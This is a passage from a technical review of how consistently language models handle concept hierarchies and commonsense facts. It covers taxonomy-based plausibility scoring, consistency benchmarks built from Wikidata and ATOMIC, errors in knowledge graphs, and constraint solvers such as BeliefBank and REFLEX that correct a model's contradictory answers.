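CCΔ can still be above 0. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60 never rise, but the middle one is 0.15 below the midpoint of its neighbours. The rule therefore does not guarantee the observed value of 0.02, but it makes a low value likely by removing every dip that would be followed by a rise.

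### The flying penguin

The same proof shows that ConceptMax can't represent an exception in which a specific category is less plausible than a general one. Suppose RoBERTa gives these invented scores for flying:

| | Penguin | Bird | Animal | CCΔ | LER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| ConceptMax | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa's scores are sensible, and they rise and then fall as Porada and colleagues expect. ConceptMax replaces the penguin's correct score with the bird's, and as a result LER, the consistency measure, falls from its worst value to its best. Like Resnik's formula, ConceptMax also scores a man giving birth at least as high as a person giving birth.

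An error high in the chain also spreads to everything below it. If RoBERTa scored *device-breathe-air* at 0.80, *armrest-breathe-air* would score at least 0.80, because WordNet classes an armrest as a device. Leaving out the top three levels of WordNet removes some of the vaguest categories but doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

Even without a systematic error, taking a maximum favours nouns with long chains. If scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of 6 would average 6/7, or 0.86, and the highest of 20 would average 20/21, or 0.95. RoBERTa's scores aren't independent, so the real effect should be smaller. But a noun could still get a higher plausibility score just because WordNet's editors divided its area more finely than others.

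### What the better agreement is worth

The consistency results are weak evidence of ConceptMax's judgment, because the test used the same WordNet chains that the method had imposed. Porada and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as expected. A fairer test of consistency would use a different taxonomy, or human ratings for the general events as well as the original ones.

AUC doesn't have this problem. The people who judged whether whales breathe air did not consult WordNet, so ConceptMax's scores could have matched their judgments less well than RoBERTa's did. Porada and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that consistency improves plausibility judgments.

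Their inspection of 100 events from each set suggests why the method might help. RoBERTa gave a high score to nonsense in only five cases, such as *turtle-climb-wind*. It somewhat more often gave a low score to ordinary events, such as *kid-use-handbag* and *basket-hold-clothes*. With RoBERTa's scores held fixed, taking the maximum can raise an event's score but never lower it, so it corrects underestimates. A more familiar word higher in the chain can raise the score of an event whose own nouns are rare.

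That explanation doesn't depend on consistency as such. Scoring roughly the same event several times may simply work better than scoring it once. Comparing ConceptMax with the average score along the chain, or giving each noun a random chain of the same length, would help to distinguish these explanations, but Porada and colleagues report neither comparison.

The gain was also uneven, and smaller on PEP-3K. That dataset contains physical events, and RoBERTa often failed on those that depend on relative size, such as a dog throwing a whale. Moving up a taxonomy discards size, because "animal" covers both a dog and a whale. Wrong word senses may also have hurt more on PEP-3K. The sense program misread the dog in *dog-cook-turkey* as a person, so ConceptMax gave the event at least the score of a person cooking.

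With an AUC of 0.74, a plausible event still ranks below an implausible one about a quarter of the time. AUC also averages over all the events, so it can rise even when the method gets every exception wrong, as long as ordinary cases of inheritance are more common in the test.

### Allowing exceptions

A better method would correct the dentist's score and leave the penguin's alone, but it would need information beyond the scores to identify the penguin as an exception. Suppose RoBERTa gives 0.20 to a dentist breathing and 0.90 to a person breathing, and also gives 0.20 to a penguin flying and 0.90 to a bird flying. The 0.20 is a mistake for the dentist but correct for the penguin. Averaging each score with the maximum would give 0.55 in both cases, which is too low for the dentist and too high for the penguin.

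Logicians have studied this problem using rules that hold typically but not always. *Know your exceptions* (2024) explains that an exception does not falsify such a rule, and compares logics by how they justify leaving the exception out. In a system called Z+, a subclass that is exceptional in one respect stops inheriting other properties too. Because penguins can't fly, for example, the system might no longer infer that they have wings. Tan (2013), in *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability*, proposes extra conditions to prevent this. If two possible situations break the same rules, except that one breaks an additional rule, that one counts as less believable, so a flightless penguin with wings is more believable than one without.

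*Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) states the principle that new evidence must be able to overturn a plausible conclusion. For example, we should stop concluding that a bird flies when we learn that it is a penguin. The principle is about added evidence rather than positions in a taxonomy, but a more specific noun does add evidence. Under ConceptMax, that evidence can only count in an event's favour, so the method breaks the principle. Logics of this kind avoid the mistake because someone has written down that penguins don't fly. Writing down such facts is feasible for a small set of rules but much harder for everything that people know about ordinary events.

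A language model might supply some of the missing information by judging whether a category suits the context. *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022) takes this approach because WordNet and Probase list a word's categories regardless of the event it appears in. The model could then accept "beverage" after the cookies and reject "dairy". But this relies on the same kind of model whose judgments need correcting.

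Gupta and colleagues corrected individual mistakes in GPT-2's plausibility judgments by editing selected weights, then checked whether each correction spread to the right statements. For example, after an edit to make "sunglasses block sun" plausible, "shades block sun" should become plausible too, but the judgment of "sunglasses block rain" should not change. On both PEP-3K and 20Q, the edited GPT-2 XL had an F1 score about 11 points higher than versions corrected by further fine-tuning. The related statements mostly used synonyms or close substitutes, so the results don't show whether a correction about birds would also apply to robins but not to penguins.

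Porada and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by asking whether a model could be consistent and still allow a specific event to be less plausible than a general one, and whether it could learn its own hierarchy instead of using WordNet. Porada's 2025 thesis still lists both questions as future work.

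## Tests and prompts built from a knowledge graph

ConceptInject and ConceptMax need access to a model's internals or its numerical scores, and many commercial chatbots offer neither. A knowledge graph can still help someone who has only the chat window. They can turn each link in the graph into questions to ask the model, and they can also write the link as a sentence and include it in the prompt.

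### From a link to a cluster of questions

Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, built a test of this kind from Wikidata's categories of medical specialists. A program turned each link into a cluster, which is a set of yes-or-no questions whose answers should all be the same. The link from "surgeon" to "medical specialist" gives four questions, shown here with invented answers:

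| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Is a surgeon a medical specialist? | Yes |
| Is a surgeon also a medical specialist? | Yes |
| Is every surgeon a medical specialist? | No |
| Is a surgeon a type of medical specialist? | Yes |

These answers could all be reasonable in ordinary English, where we can say that birds fly even though penguins don't. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues rule out such exceptions by defining "yes" to mean that the answer holds for every instance, so the "no" contradicts the other three answers and the cluster counts as inconsistent. If a model answers "no" four times, its answers are wrong but consistent with each other. The researchers call such a cluster incomplete, because the model may lack information about the link.

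They made 119 clusters of five types:

| Type | Clusters | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 15 | Is a surgeon a medical specialist? | Yes |
| Reversed link | 15 | Is every medical specialist a surgeon? | No |
| Unrelated pair | 66 | Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist? | No |
| Path of several links | 12 | Is an orthopedic pediatric surgeon a medical specialist? | Yes |
| Inherited property | 11 | Is surgery an orthopedic pediatric surgeon's field? | Yes |

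A test can mislead if the correct answer to every question is "yes". Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi (*Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs*, 2024) gave five models 106 statements that followed from small ontologies about subjects such as animals and football. Llama 2 7B looked almost perfectly consistent because it called 104 of them true and only once rejected a statement that followed from others it had accepted. But when the researchers also included false category links, only about a fifth of the links that the model called true were correct.

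The opposite habit, always answering "no", would cause trouble in the surgeon test, where "no" is the correct answer for 81 of the 119 clusters. A model with this habit would have no mixed clusters, but it would have incomplete clusters for all 15 single links. None of the nine models that Uceda-Sosa and colleagues tested had more than four.

### Results for nine models

The models date from 2022 and 2023. The table gives the share of clusters that the paper counts as inconsistent, first with a simple prompt and then with relevant facts added.

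| Model | Simple prompt | With added facts |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 41% | 14% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 34% | 9% |
| FLAN-UL2 | 33% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, compressed | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 27% | 11% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25% | 10% |
| Falcon 180B | 19% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 16% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 9% | 5% |

These totals match the paper's more detailed figures only if they include the incomplete clusters. Without those clusters, the highest rate is 38% instead of 41%. Model size did not reliably predict consistency, since Mistral 7B was more consistent than Falcon, which has about 25 times as many parameters.

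Counting mixed clusters makes a few slips look like a lot of inconsistency. If a model answers each question wrongly 5% of the time, at random, the share of four-question clusters with mixed answers is:

1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.19

A rate of 19% is therefore compatible with a model that nearly always answers correctly. Guessing would produce mixed answers in about 88% of clusters. A graded measure would distinguish a single error from widespread inconsistency. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) scores a set of answers by the smallest proportion that would have to change to remove every contradiction. If a model says that Ann was born before Bob, Bob before Cai and Cai before Ann, one of the three answers has to change, so the score is 1/3. By this measure, the surgeon cluster above would score 1/4.

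Inherited properties looked hardest, with every model giving mixed answers in at least four of the 11 clusters. But mixed answers in these clusters don't always contradict each other. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues give an example with three questions: whether a surgeon's field is surgery, whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, and whether that person's field is surgery. Only the answers "yes, yes, no" break the rule of inheritance. A model that answers "yes, no, yes" is wrong about the category, but its answers are consistent. Five of the six possible mixed patterns are mistaken without being contradictory, so the reported rate of mixed answers is an upper limit on failures of inheritance.

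The researchers also wrote ten workplace policies, such as a rule that only pediatric surgeons may operate on patients under 18, and asked 14 questions about how each one applied to different specialists. Even the most accurate models got 14% of the answers wrong. Mistral 7B, which had done best on the clusters, got some answers right and others wrong for six of the ten policies. It had answered direct questions about categories consistently, but it did not always apply the categories correctly.

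### Adding the missed facts to the prompt

To improve consistency, Uceda-Sosa and colleagues collected the facts that the models had missed and put the same list in every prompt. They made the list by turning test questions into statements, so "Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon?" became "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon". The share of inconsistent clusters fell for all nine models, to between 5% and 14%.

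Much of this improvement could come from copying, since a model that finds the matching sentence can answer correctly without using the hierarchy. A better test would supply only two links, that every pediatric surgeon is a surgeon and that every surgeon is a medical specialist, and then ask whether every pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist. The study did not include such a test. It also did not try adding irrelevant sentences, although random facts had helped K-BERT about as much as correct ones.

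For some uses, people want the model to copy the facts in the prompt. A bicycle is a vehicle in everyday speech, but a vehicle insurance policy may exclude it, and the insurer's chatbot should follow the policy. The remaining inconsistency is a bigger problem for that purpose, because the models gave contradictory answers even with the relevant facts in the prompt. With those facts added, eight of the nine models had no mixed answers on paths, but every model still had mixed answers in 6% to 14% of clusters on single, reversed and unrelated links. Mistral 7B got slightly worse on these links, going from four mixed clusters to six.

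A smaller test with 84 clusters about home equity loans gave less encouraging results. According to the paper's column of improvements, five of the nine models became less consistent when the researchers added facts, and Mistral 7B declined the most, by six percentage points. The other four improved by 11 to 18 points. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues say the declines are probably not statistically significant. However, the before-and-after percentages in the same table show a decline for only three models, Mistral 7B and the two versions of Llama 2. These results are weak evidence that added facts do harm, but they suggest that added facts may not help a model that was already fairly consistent.

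### Predicting an answer from background facts

A cluster tests logically connected answers. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) studied a looser connection in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*. They asked whether a model's answers about related facts predict whether it will answer a question correctly. For instance, a model that correctly answers that trees grow on mountains and that mountains can have tundra might be more likely to answer correctly whether peaks usually rise above the tree line. The practical aim is to tell people when they can trust a model.

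The main questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test that its creators derived from ConceptNet. For each one, Sahu and colleagues found pairs of concepts in the question and its answer choices that ConceptNet links directly. They turned each link into a yes-or-no question, such as whether books are used for school. Because some models tended to say "yes" to everything, they paired each true fact with a false one, which they made by replacing the second concept with a random common word that ConceptNet does not link to the first in that way. The model's knowledge of the background is then:

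background score = (share of true facts accepted + share of false facts rejected) ÷ 2

A model that always says "yes" scores 0.5. To reduce the effect of wording, the researchers phrased each question in several ways, with several pairs of possible answers such as "true" and "false", and took the answer with the highest probability under the model.

Conceptual consistency is the average precision with which the background score predicts a correct answer. To calculate it, one ranks the main questions from the highest background score to the lowest. For each question the model answered correctly, one takes the share of correct answers up to and including that question, then averages these shares. Suppose four questions have background scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the model answers the first and third correctly. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so its conceptual consistency is 0.83. If it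 had answered only the last two correctly, its conceptual consistency would be 0.42.

Sahu and colleagues tested ten models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, from the OPT, GPT (EleutherAI) and T0 families. They plotted the scores without listing them, and described them as low in absolute terms. Consistency generally increased with size, but OPT-66B did no better than OPT-30B, and these two had the highest scores. T0 did much worse, even though its training included CommonsenseQA. Larger models also answered more of the main questions correctly, but their knowledge of the background facts improved less.

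The effect of model size is hard to interpret because average precision depends on accuracy. If the background score predicted nothing, a model that answered 30% of the main questions correctly would get an average precision of about 0.3, and one that answered 60% correctly would get about 0.6. Larger models would therefore look more consistent even if their background knowledge was unrelated to their answers. AUC avoids this problem because its chance level is 0.5 at any accuracy, but Sahu and colleagues did not report it.

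Their measure also differs from consistency in the sense of breaking no stated rule. A model that is wrong about both the mountain and the background facts improves its score because its failure was predictable, even though it might still contradict itself about mountains.

### CoCo

A larger benchmark, CoCo, combines the two approaches by testing a fact and then testing what a model can do with it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, built 39,002 sets of questions from ATOMIC, the graph of everyday events that He and colleagues also used. There are about 97,000 questions in all, each with five possible answers. The sets have three levels:

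- Memorisation (18,000 sets) asks for one fact from the graph, for example that someone who played football feels tired.
- Comprehension (13,060 sets) repeats the fact with three rewordings that are meant to be more general, such as playing a sport or doing something tiring.
- Application (7,942 sets) requires a model to combine two or three facts. Someone who played football feels tired, and someone who feels tired wants to rest, so what does a person want after playing football?

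The memorisation score is plain accuracy. The comprehension score is the average share of reworded questions that a model answers correctly, counting only events for which it knew the original fact. The application level has three scores:

reasoning = correct answers to combined questions ÷ all combined questions

faithfulness = correct combined answers with every separate fact known ÷ correct combined answers

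application = correct combined answers with every separate fact known ÷ sets with every separate fact known

| | Memorisation | Comprehension | Reasoning | Faithfulness | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (sample) | 91 | 94 | 88 | 90 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 87 | 65 | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75 | 86 | 63 | 47 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 | 81 | 57 | 44 | 69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66 | 83 | 56 | 44 | 68 |
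| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 81 | 51 | 40 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 61 | 79 | 52 | 43 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 79 | 49 | 40 | 59 |

The models had the most trouble with questions that require two steps in sequence, like the one about football and rest. GPT-4o correctly answered only 46% of the simplest questions of that kind, compared with 82% of those that ask what two events have in common.

Li and colleagues take the low faithfulness scores as a sign that models struggle to stay internally consistent. The scores themselves suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models often didn't know all the facts. From the three definitions, the share of sets in which a model knew every fact must be:

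share with every fact known = reasoning × faithfulness ÷ application

For GPT-4o, this averages about 43% over the four kinds of combined question. If knowing the facts had made no difference to its combined answers, its faithfulness would also have been about 43%, but it was 50%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o answered about 58% of combined questions correctly when it had missed at least one fact, compared with 75% when it knew them all. Knowing the facts helped, but the model often answered correctly without knowing them all. It may have eliminated the wrong options or used other knowledge. Li and colleagues checked cases by hand and found some correct answers that relied on facts other than the ones they had expected.

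The comprehension scores are weaker evidence of how models handle categories than the name suggests. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote the general versions, and Vera, a language model that rates plausibility, removed those it scored below 0.5. The test therefore depends on judgments from the kind of model it is meant to examine. Among the published examples, "adopts a dog" becomes adopting a "loyal companion", a "four-legged friend" or a "faithful friend". These are other names for a dog, not categories above it in a taxonomy. A model can get them right by recognizing the rewording, without extending a judgment from one level of generality to another.

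Other items are odd, such as one in which a person who acts strangely then wants "to get to safety". One of the researchers answered 100 random questions and got 87% right, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

Li and colleagues also tried telling the model to identify the main event, recall a relevant fact and then work out the answer. This prompt, called KnowCoT, supplies no facts from the graph. It raised GPT-4o's average over the five scores from 71.4 to 75.1. The instruction "Let's think step by step" alone raised it to 73.1, so asking for a relevant fact added two points. The other six models gained two to three points in total. The paper's figure of 14.81 points is the sum of GPT-4o's gains on the three application scores.

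The newest models in these studies date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published results from the surgeon clusters, Sahu and colleagues' measure or CoCo for a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Ontology facts in recent prompts

Recent systems use ontologies in more elaborate ways, but their results mostly concern accuracy. *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026) lets a language model query an ontology while answering a question. The model can check, for example, whether one category falls under another, and a formal reasoner, a program that derives what follows from the ontology's rules, returns "Entailed" or "Not Entailed". The language model then doesn't have to infer links several steps up the hierarchy itself.

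On questions that Yang and colleagues built from large ontologies of genes, food and medicine, Llama-3-8B scored 44.3% with this system and 28.9% with the best alternative. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.7% and 49.7%, respectively. The model also rates how strongly the evidence supports each answer, and answers with higher ratings were generally more accurate. This rating, unlike a cluster, concerns only the match between one answer and its evidence. A model could therefore give a well-supported answer about surgeons and a conflicting one about pediatric surgeons if it looked up different evidence each time.

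*OntoTune* (2025) trains a model on the cases where its answer changes when the prompt includes a concept's definition, synonyms and hypernyms from an ontology. The aim is for the model to give the ontology-guided answer even when the prompt doesn't include this information.

The closest test of consistency on current models uses a hierarchy of rules, not concepts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines models that judge behaviour against OpenAI's published specification for its own models. A model's verdict on the complete set of rules should equal the highest of the verdicts that it gives on the rules one at a time:

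verdict on all rules = max(verdict on rule 1, …, verdict on rule n)

The researchers gave each model 500 scenarios, with and without the five levels that determine which rules take priority. Adding the levels made Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna significantly more consistent, but made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 significantly less consistent. Olmo-3-32B did not change significantly. The levels also changed which other rules a model was shown when it judged a single one, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Still, describing a hierarchy in the prompt does not reliably make a current model more consistent.

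A model that passes one consistency test may fail another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) treats the organisation of concepts as one of several kinds of consistency, and warns that models can be stable in one kind and unstable in another.

### Errors and contestable links in the graphs

All these methods treat the graph as a standard, but the graphs contain many mistakes. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) reports that Wikidata's volunteers have built a hierarchy of between 115,000 and 17 million classes, depending on how one counts. It describes problems such as loops of subclasses, and explains that errors accumulate because Wikidata has few tools for finding them and doesn't prioritize fixing them.

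*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) reports that one error above "gene" in Wikidata's class hierarchy caused contradictions in a large number of categories below it. A more limited error made "linguistic rights activist" a subclass of "social movement" as well as of "political activist", so each activist was both an abstract entity and a concrete object. Removing the link to "social movement" solves that case.

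In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) drew random samples of 100 entries from six fields. They flagged at least 40% of entries as structurally incorrect in most fields, and between 80% and nearly 100% in some, such as genetics and geography. Their rules were very strict, though. They flagged an entry if Wikidata treated it both as a class and as an instance of a class, and they acknowledge that such entries often reflect the many aspects of a concept rather than an editor's mistake.

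Uceda-Sosa and colleagues merged "is an instance of" with "is a subclass of" because they found Wikidata's use of the two arbitrary. This can produce false conclusions in tests that follow several links. For example, a particular doctor is an instance of a surgeon, and "surgeon" is an instance of a profession, but the doctor is not a profession. One of the paths in their test also places an orthopedic pediatric surgeon under a category called "orthopedics not surgeon". The category may only be badly named, but it would be reasonable for a model to reject the link.

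Two graphs can also disagree without either being plainly wrong. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, point out that Wikidata places "journalist" directly under "writer", while DBpedia, a graph that draws on Wikipedia, places it directly under "person". Whether every journalist is a writer depends on whether "journalist" covers photojournalists and radio reporters. A model that answers no would fail a test built from Wikidata's link, but a test built from DBpedia's link would not include the question.

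A wrong link distorts the results less in the simplest clusters than in those that follow a path. If a model correctly rejects the link from "linguistic rights activist" to "social movement" in all four phrasings, the test marks the simple cluster as incomplete, not inconsistent. In a cluster that follows a path, the same model might correctly accept that a social movement is an abstract entity and correctly deny that an activist is one. Because these answers are mixed, the test would count them as inconsistent even though they are all right.

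Missing links cause a different error, in which a true statement is counted as false. Sahu and colleagues treated a statement as false if ConceptNet did not contain it, but a graph can omit a fact because it is too obvious to mention, just as the property lists behind *COMPS* originally left out breathing for most animals. The effect on Sahu and colleagues' scores may be small, because replacing a word at random usually produces a false statement. Yang and colleagues avoid this error by telling the model that "Not Entailed" does not mean false.

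Models' training data also includes parts of these graphs. When Ranaldi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of 36 kinds of person in DBpedia's hierarchy, it named the class directly above in 94% of cases. It did so for only one of three classes under "species". Llama-3-8B named the class above for 19% of the kinds of person and for none of the classes under "species". A model that has memorised a graph's links may do well on a test made from them but be less consistent about categories that the graph leaves out.

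Errors matter most when they go into the prompt, because a model that follows a false statement will give consistent but wrong answers. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) therefore checks the supplied facts against each other. If Sam is listed as Mia's parent and Mia as Sam's sister, the system reports the conflict and does not answer. It also flags two different values for a relation that almost always has just one, such as a person's place of birth. This check can find an error only if it contradicts another supplied fact, so it would not catch the link from linguistic rights activists to social movements if that were the only fact in the prompt.

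## Correcting a model's answers with a constraint solver

The system in *Less but Sufficient* declines to answer when the facts it receives conflict. Another approach is to work out which statement to change. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model released in 2021, which answers that sparrows are birds and that birds have feet, but also that sparrows don't have feet. Logic shows that these answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. The model's confidence in each answer may help identify the wrong one.

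### The cheapest set of answers

The usual procedure has three steps. Researchers ask a model many related questions and record each answer with its confidence. They write rules that link the answers, and give each rule a weight. A constraint solver, a program that searches through combinations of true and false, then finds the combination with the lowest cost:

cost = λ × (sum of the confidences of the changed answers) + (sum of the weights of the broken rules)

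The number λ sets how much the model's answers count relative to the rules. Finding the set of answers that best fits both is a weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. The solver corrects the answers without changing the language model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 0.90 confident that a swallow is a bird, 0.95 confident that birds have wings, and 0.60 confident that a swallow does not have wings. One rule, with a weight of 0.80, requires the swallow to have wings if the first two statements are true. With λ = 1, the options are:

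| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change nothing and break the rule | 0.80 |
| A swallow has wings | 0.60 |
| A swallow is not a bird | 0.90 |
| Birds do not have wings | 0.95 |

Changing more than one answer carries a penalty of at least 1.50, so the solver concludes that a swallow has wings. But if the model were only 0.50 confident that a swallow is a bird, the solution with the lowest penalty would be that it isn't one. The three answers would then be consistent, but two of them would be wrong.

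Because the rules have finite weights, the solver can preserve exceptions, which isn't possible when taking the maximum along a category chain. If a model is 0.95 confident that penguins don't fly, the solver keeps that answer, because breaking a rule with a weight of 0.80 carries a smaller penalty than changing it. If the model is only 0.60 confident that dentists don't breathe, the solver corrects the answer. This works only if the model is more confident about real exceptions than about its mistakes.

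### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied this procedure to Macaw's answers about animals and plants. They chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and turned ConceptNet's facts about them into rules like "if X is a dog, X has a tail", removing false ones by hand. They also assumed that neighbouring categories in ConceptNet and WordNet exclude each other, so that nothing is both a bird and a fish. This produced 2,612 rules. Weaker rules in the reverse direction, for instance from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail, discourage the trivial solution in which every statement is false.

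The researchers asked the model about 12,525 statements on 85 kinds of animal and plant, in ten batches. After each batch, the solver revised all the answers so far. The researchers also tried feedback, which adds three earlier answers about the same animal or plant to each new question. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but changed to the correct answer when the prompt included the fact that swallows are not fish.

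In the table, consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. A rule applies only when the answers meet its condition.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random answers on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Random facts helped K-BERT about as much as correct ones. In contrast, earlier answers about other animals and plants made no significant difference to Macaw, so its improvement from feedback did not come from extra text alone. Feedback can also lead to further mistakes. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, adding that answer to the prompt led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

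The solver was well suited to Macaw's errors. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom, and that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Macaw also accepted that a pine is a tree, so denying that it is a plant would have broken several other rules, and the solver removed "vertebrate" instead.

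However, the F1 scores partly depend on how Kassner and colleagues labelled the statements. They labelled by hand only the statements that did not follow from others, and used the rules to label the rest. The solver then applied the same rules to the model's answers, so the rules could hardly be wrong in this test. We therefore can't infer from the gain how much a solver would help with an ordinary knowledge graph, whose rules are less accurate.

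Even here, the solver sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but several weak rules linked catching mice and having a tail to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat."

### Rules from an inference model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Mitchell and colleagues used a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, turns these judgments into rules and discards the uncertain ones. On the BeliefBank questions, it raised the F1 score of the same-sized Macaw model from 83.1 to 91.4, compared with 86.2 using the hand-collected rules. A larger Macaw model improved from 85.5 to 93.1, or to 90.5 with the hand-collected rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering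 relations may work better than strictly following rules written in advance.

They also found that the solver can wrongly reject a true statement that has many consequences. Suppose the model believes with a confidence of 0.90 that a swallow is a bird. This implies ten other statements, and the model wrongly denies two of them with a confidence of 0.60 each. If each rule has a weight of 0.80, the penalty is 1.20 for correcting both mistakes, 1.60 for breaking both rules, and only 0.90 for denying that a swallow is a bird. The eight consequences that the model got right add no penalty to that denial, because a rule can't be broken when its condition is false. ConCoRD compensates by adding a reward when a statement and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved its results.

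### Parts of everyday things

Spatial relations are another source of rules, because rules about "above" and "below" have few exceptions. For *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2023) asked people to draw diagrams of 100 everyday things, such as a tree, an egg and a flashlight, and to mark how the parts relate. Three people drew each thing. The researchers used the diagrams to produce 11,720 true-or-false questions, such as whether a tree's trunk is above its roots.

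The models were text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Macaw. The solver had to satisfy every rule, so the corrected answers had no violations. The table gives accuracy before and after correction, and the share of applicable rules that each model's original answers violated.

| | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy after correction | 70.3% | 79.3% |
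| If A is next to B, B is next to A | 66% broken | 30% broken |
| A and B can't each be above the other | 23% broken | 65% broken |
| If A is above B, B is below A | 71% broken | 34% broken |
| If A is above B and B is above C, A is above C | 32% broken | 10% broken |
| All applicable rules | 43% broken | 19% broken |

At first, neither model scored much better than the 59% it would have got by answering "true" every time. Macaw's overall violation rate looks low because about three-quarters of the checks on its answers involved the last rule, which it seldom broke. Giving the four kinds of rule equal weight raises the violation rates to 48% for GPT-3 and 35% for Macaw.

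How often each model answered "true" explains much of the pattern. GPT-3 called only 13% of the relations true, so it often accepted a relation and then denied the matching one. Macaw called 58% true and often accepted both of two incompatible relations. If the models had answered "true" at random at these rates, they would have failed about 13% and 58% of the checks on the second rule, but both failed more. They may have been judging whether "above" suits a pair of parts, without keeping track of which part comes first.

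The gain of 16 to 20 points is large, but the questions overlap. People marked 2,752 relations, and Gu and colleagues used the four kinds of rule to derive the remaining questions and their answers. For example, "the trunk is above the roots" implies that the roots are below the trunk, that the roots are not above the trunk and that the trunk is not below the roots. The solver gets all four answers right or all four wrong, depending on which direction it chooses, so the improvement still shows that the models' confidences contained useful information about the objects.

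### REFLEX

A model can also supply its own rules. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022) had a model explain why an answer might be true or false, then used a solver to choose among the conflicting explanations. The method did better than prompts with worked examples on three tests of commonsense reasoning and fact-checking. But it didn't check whether the model accepted the rules implied by its own explanations.

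REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, adds that check. Take the question of whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth:

1. The system turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. The model proposes reasons for the statement, for instance that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal.
3. The system asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons together imply the statement. It records the confidence of each answer.
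4. It repeats the process for each reason, up to five levels deep, and also adds the negation of every statement.
5. A solver finds the cheapest set of answers. The rules include the model's own inferences, a preference for accepting exactly one of a statement and its negation, and a preference for a single answer to the question.

The model at first accepted that both the giraffe and the spider give live birth, and was more confident about the spider. After correction, the system chose the giraffe.

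The underlying model was Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science:

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339 questions) | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

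Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy barely changed. The consistency gain is unsurprising because the solver minimises violations of much the same rules used to measure consistency. On a separate set of questions, removing the rules about negation lowered consistency from 96.1 to 90.4, while removing the inferences lowered it only to 93.8. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting cases where the model accepted or rejected both a statement and its negation. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on that separate set, but Kassner and colleagues had used it to tune the system's settings, and most of the gain disappeared on new questions.

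Unlike the BeliefBank labels, these exam answers did not come from the solver's rules. The same model also produced both the rules and the mistakes. For example, Entailer proposed the rule that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. This rule misapplies property inheritance, because not minding the absence of movement in general doesn't extend to every kind of movement.

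### Dates, places and family trees

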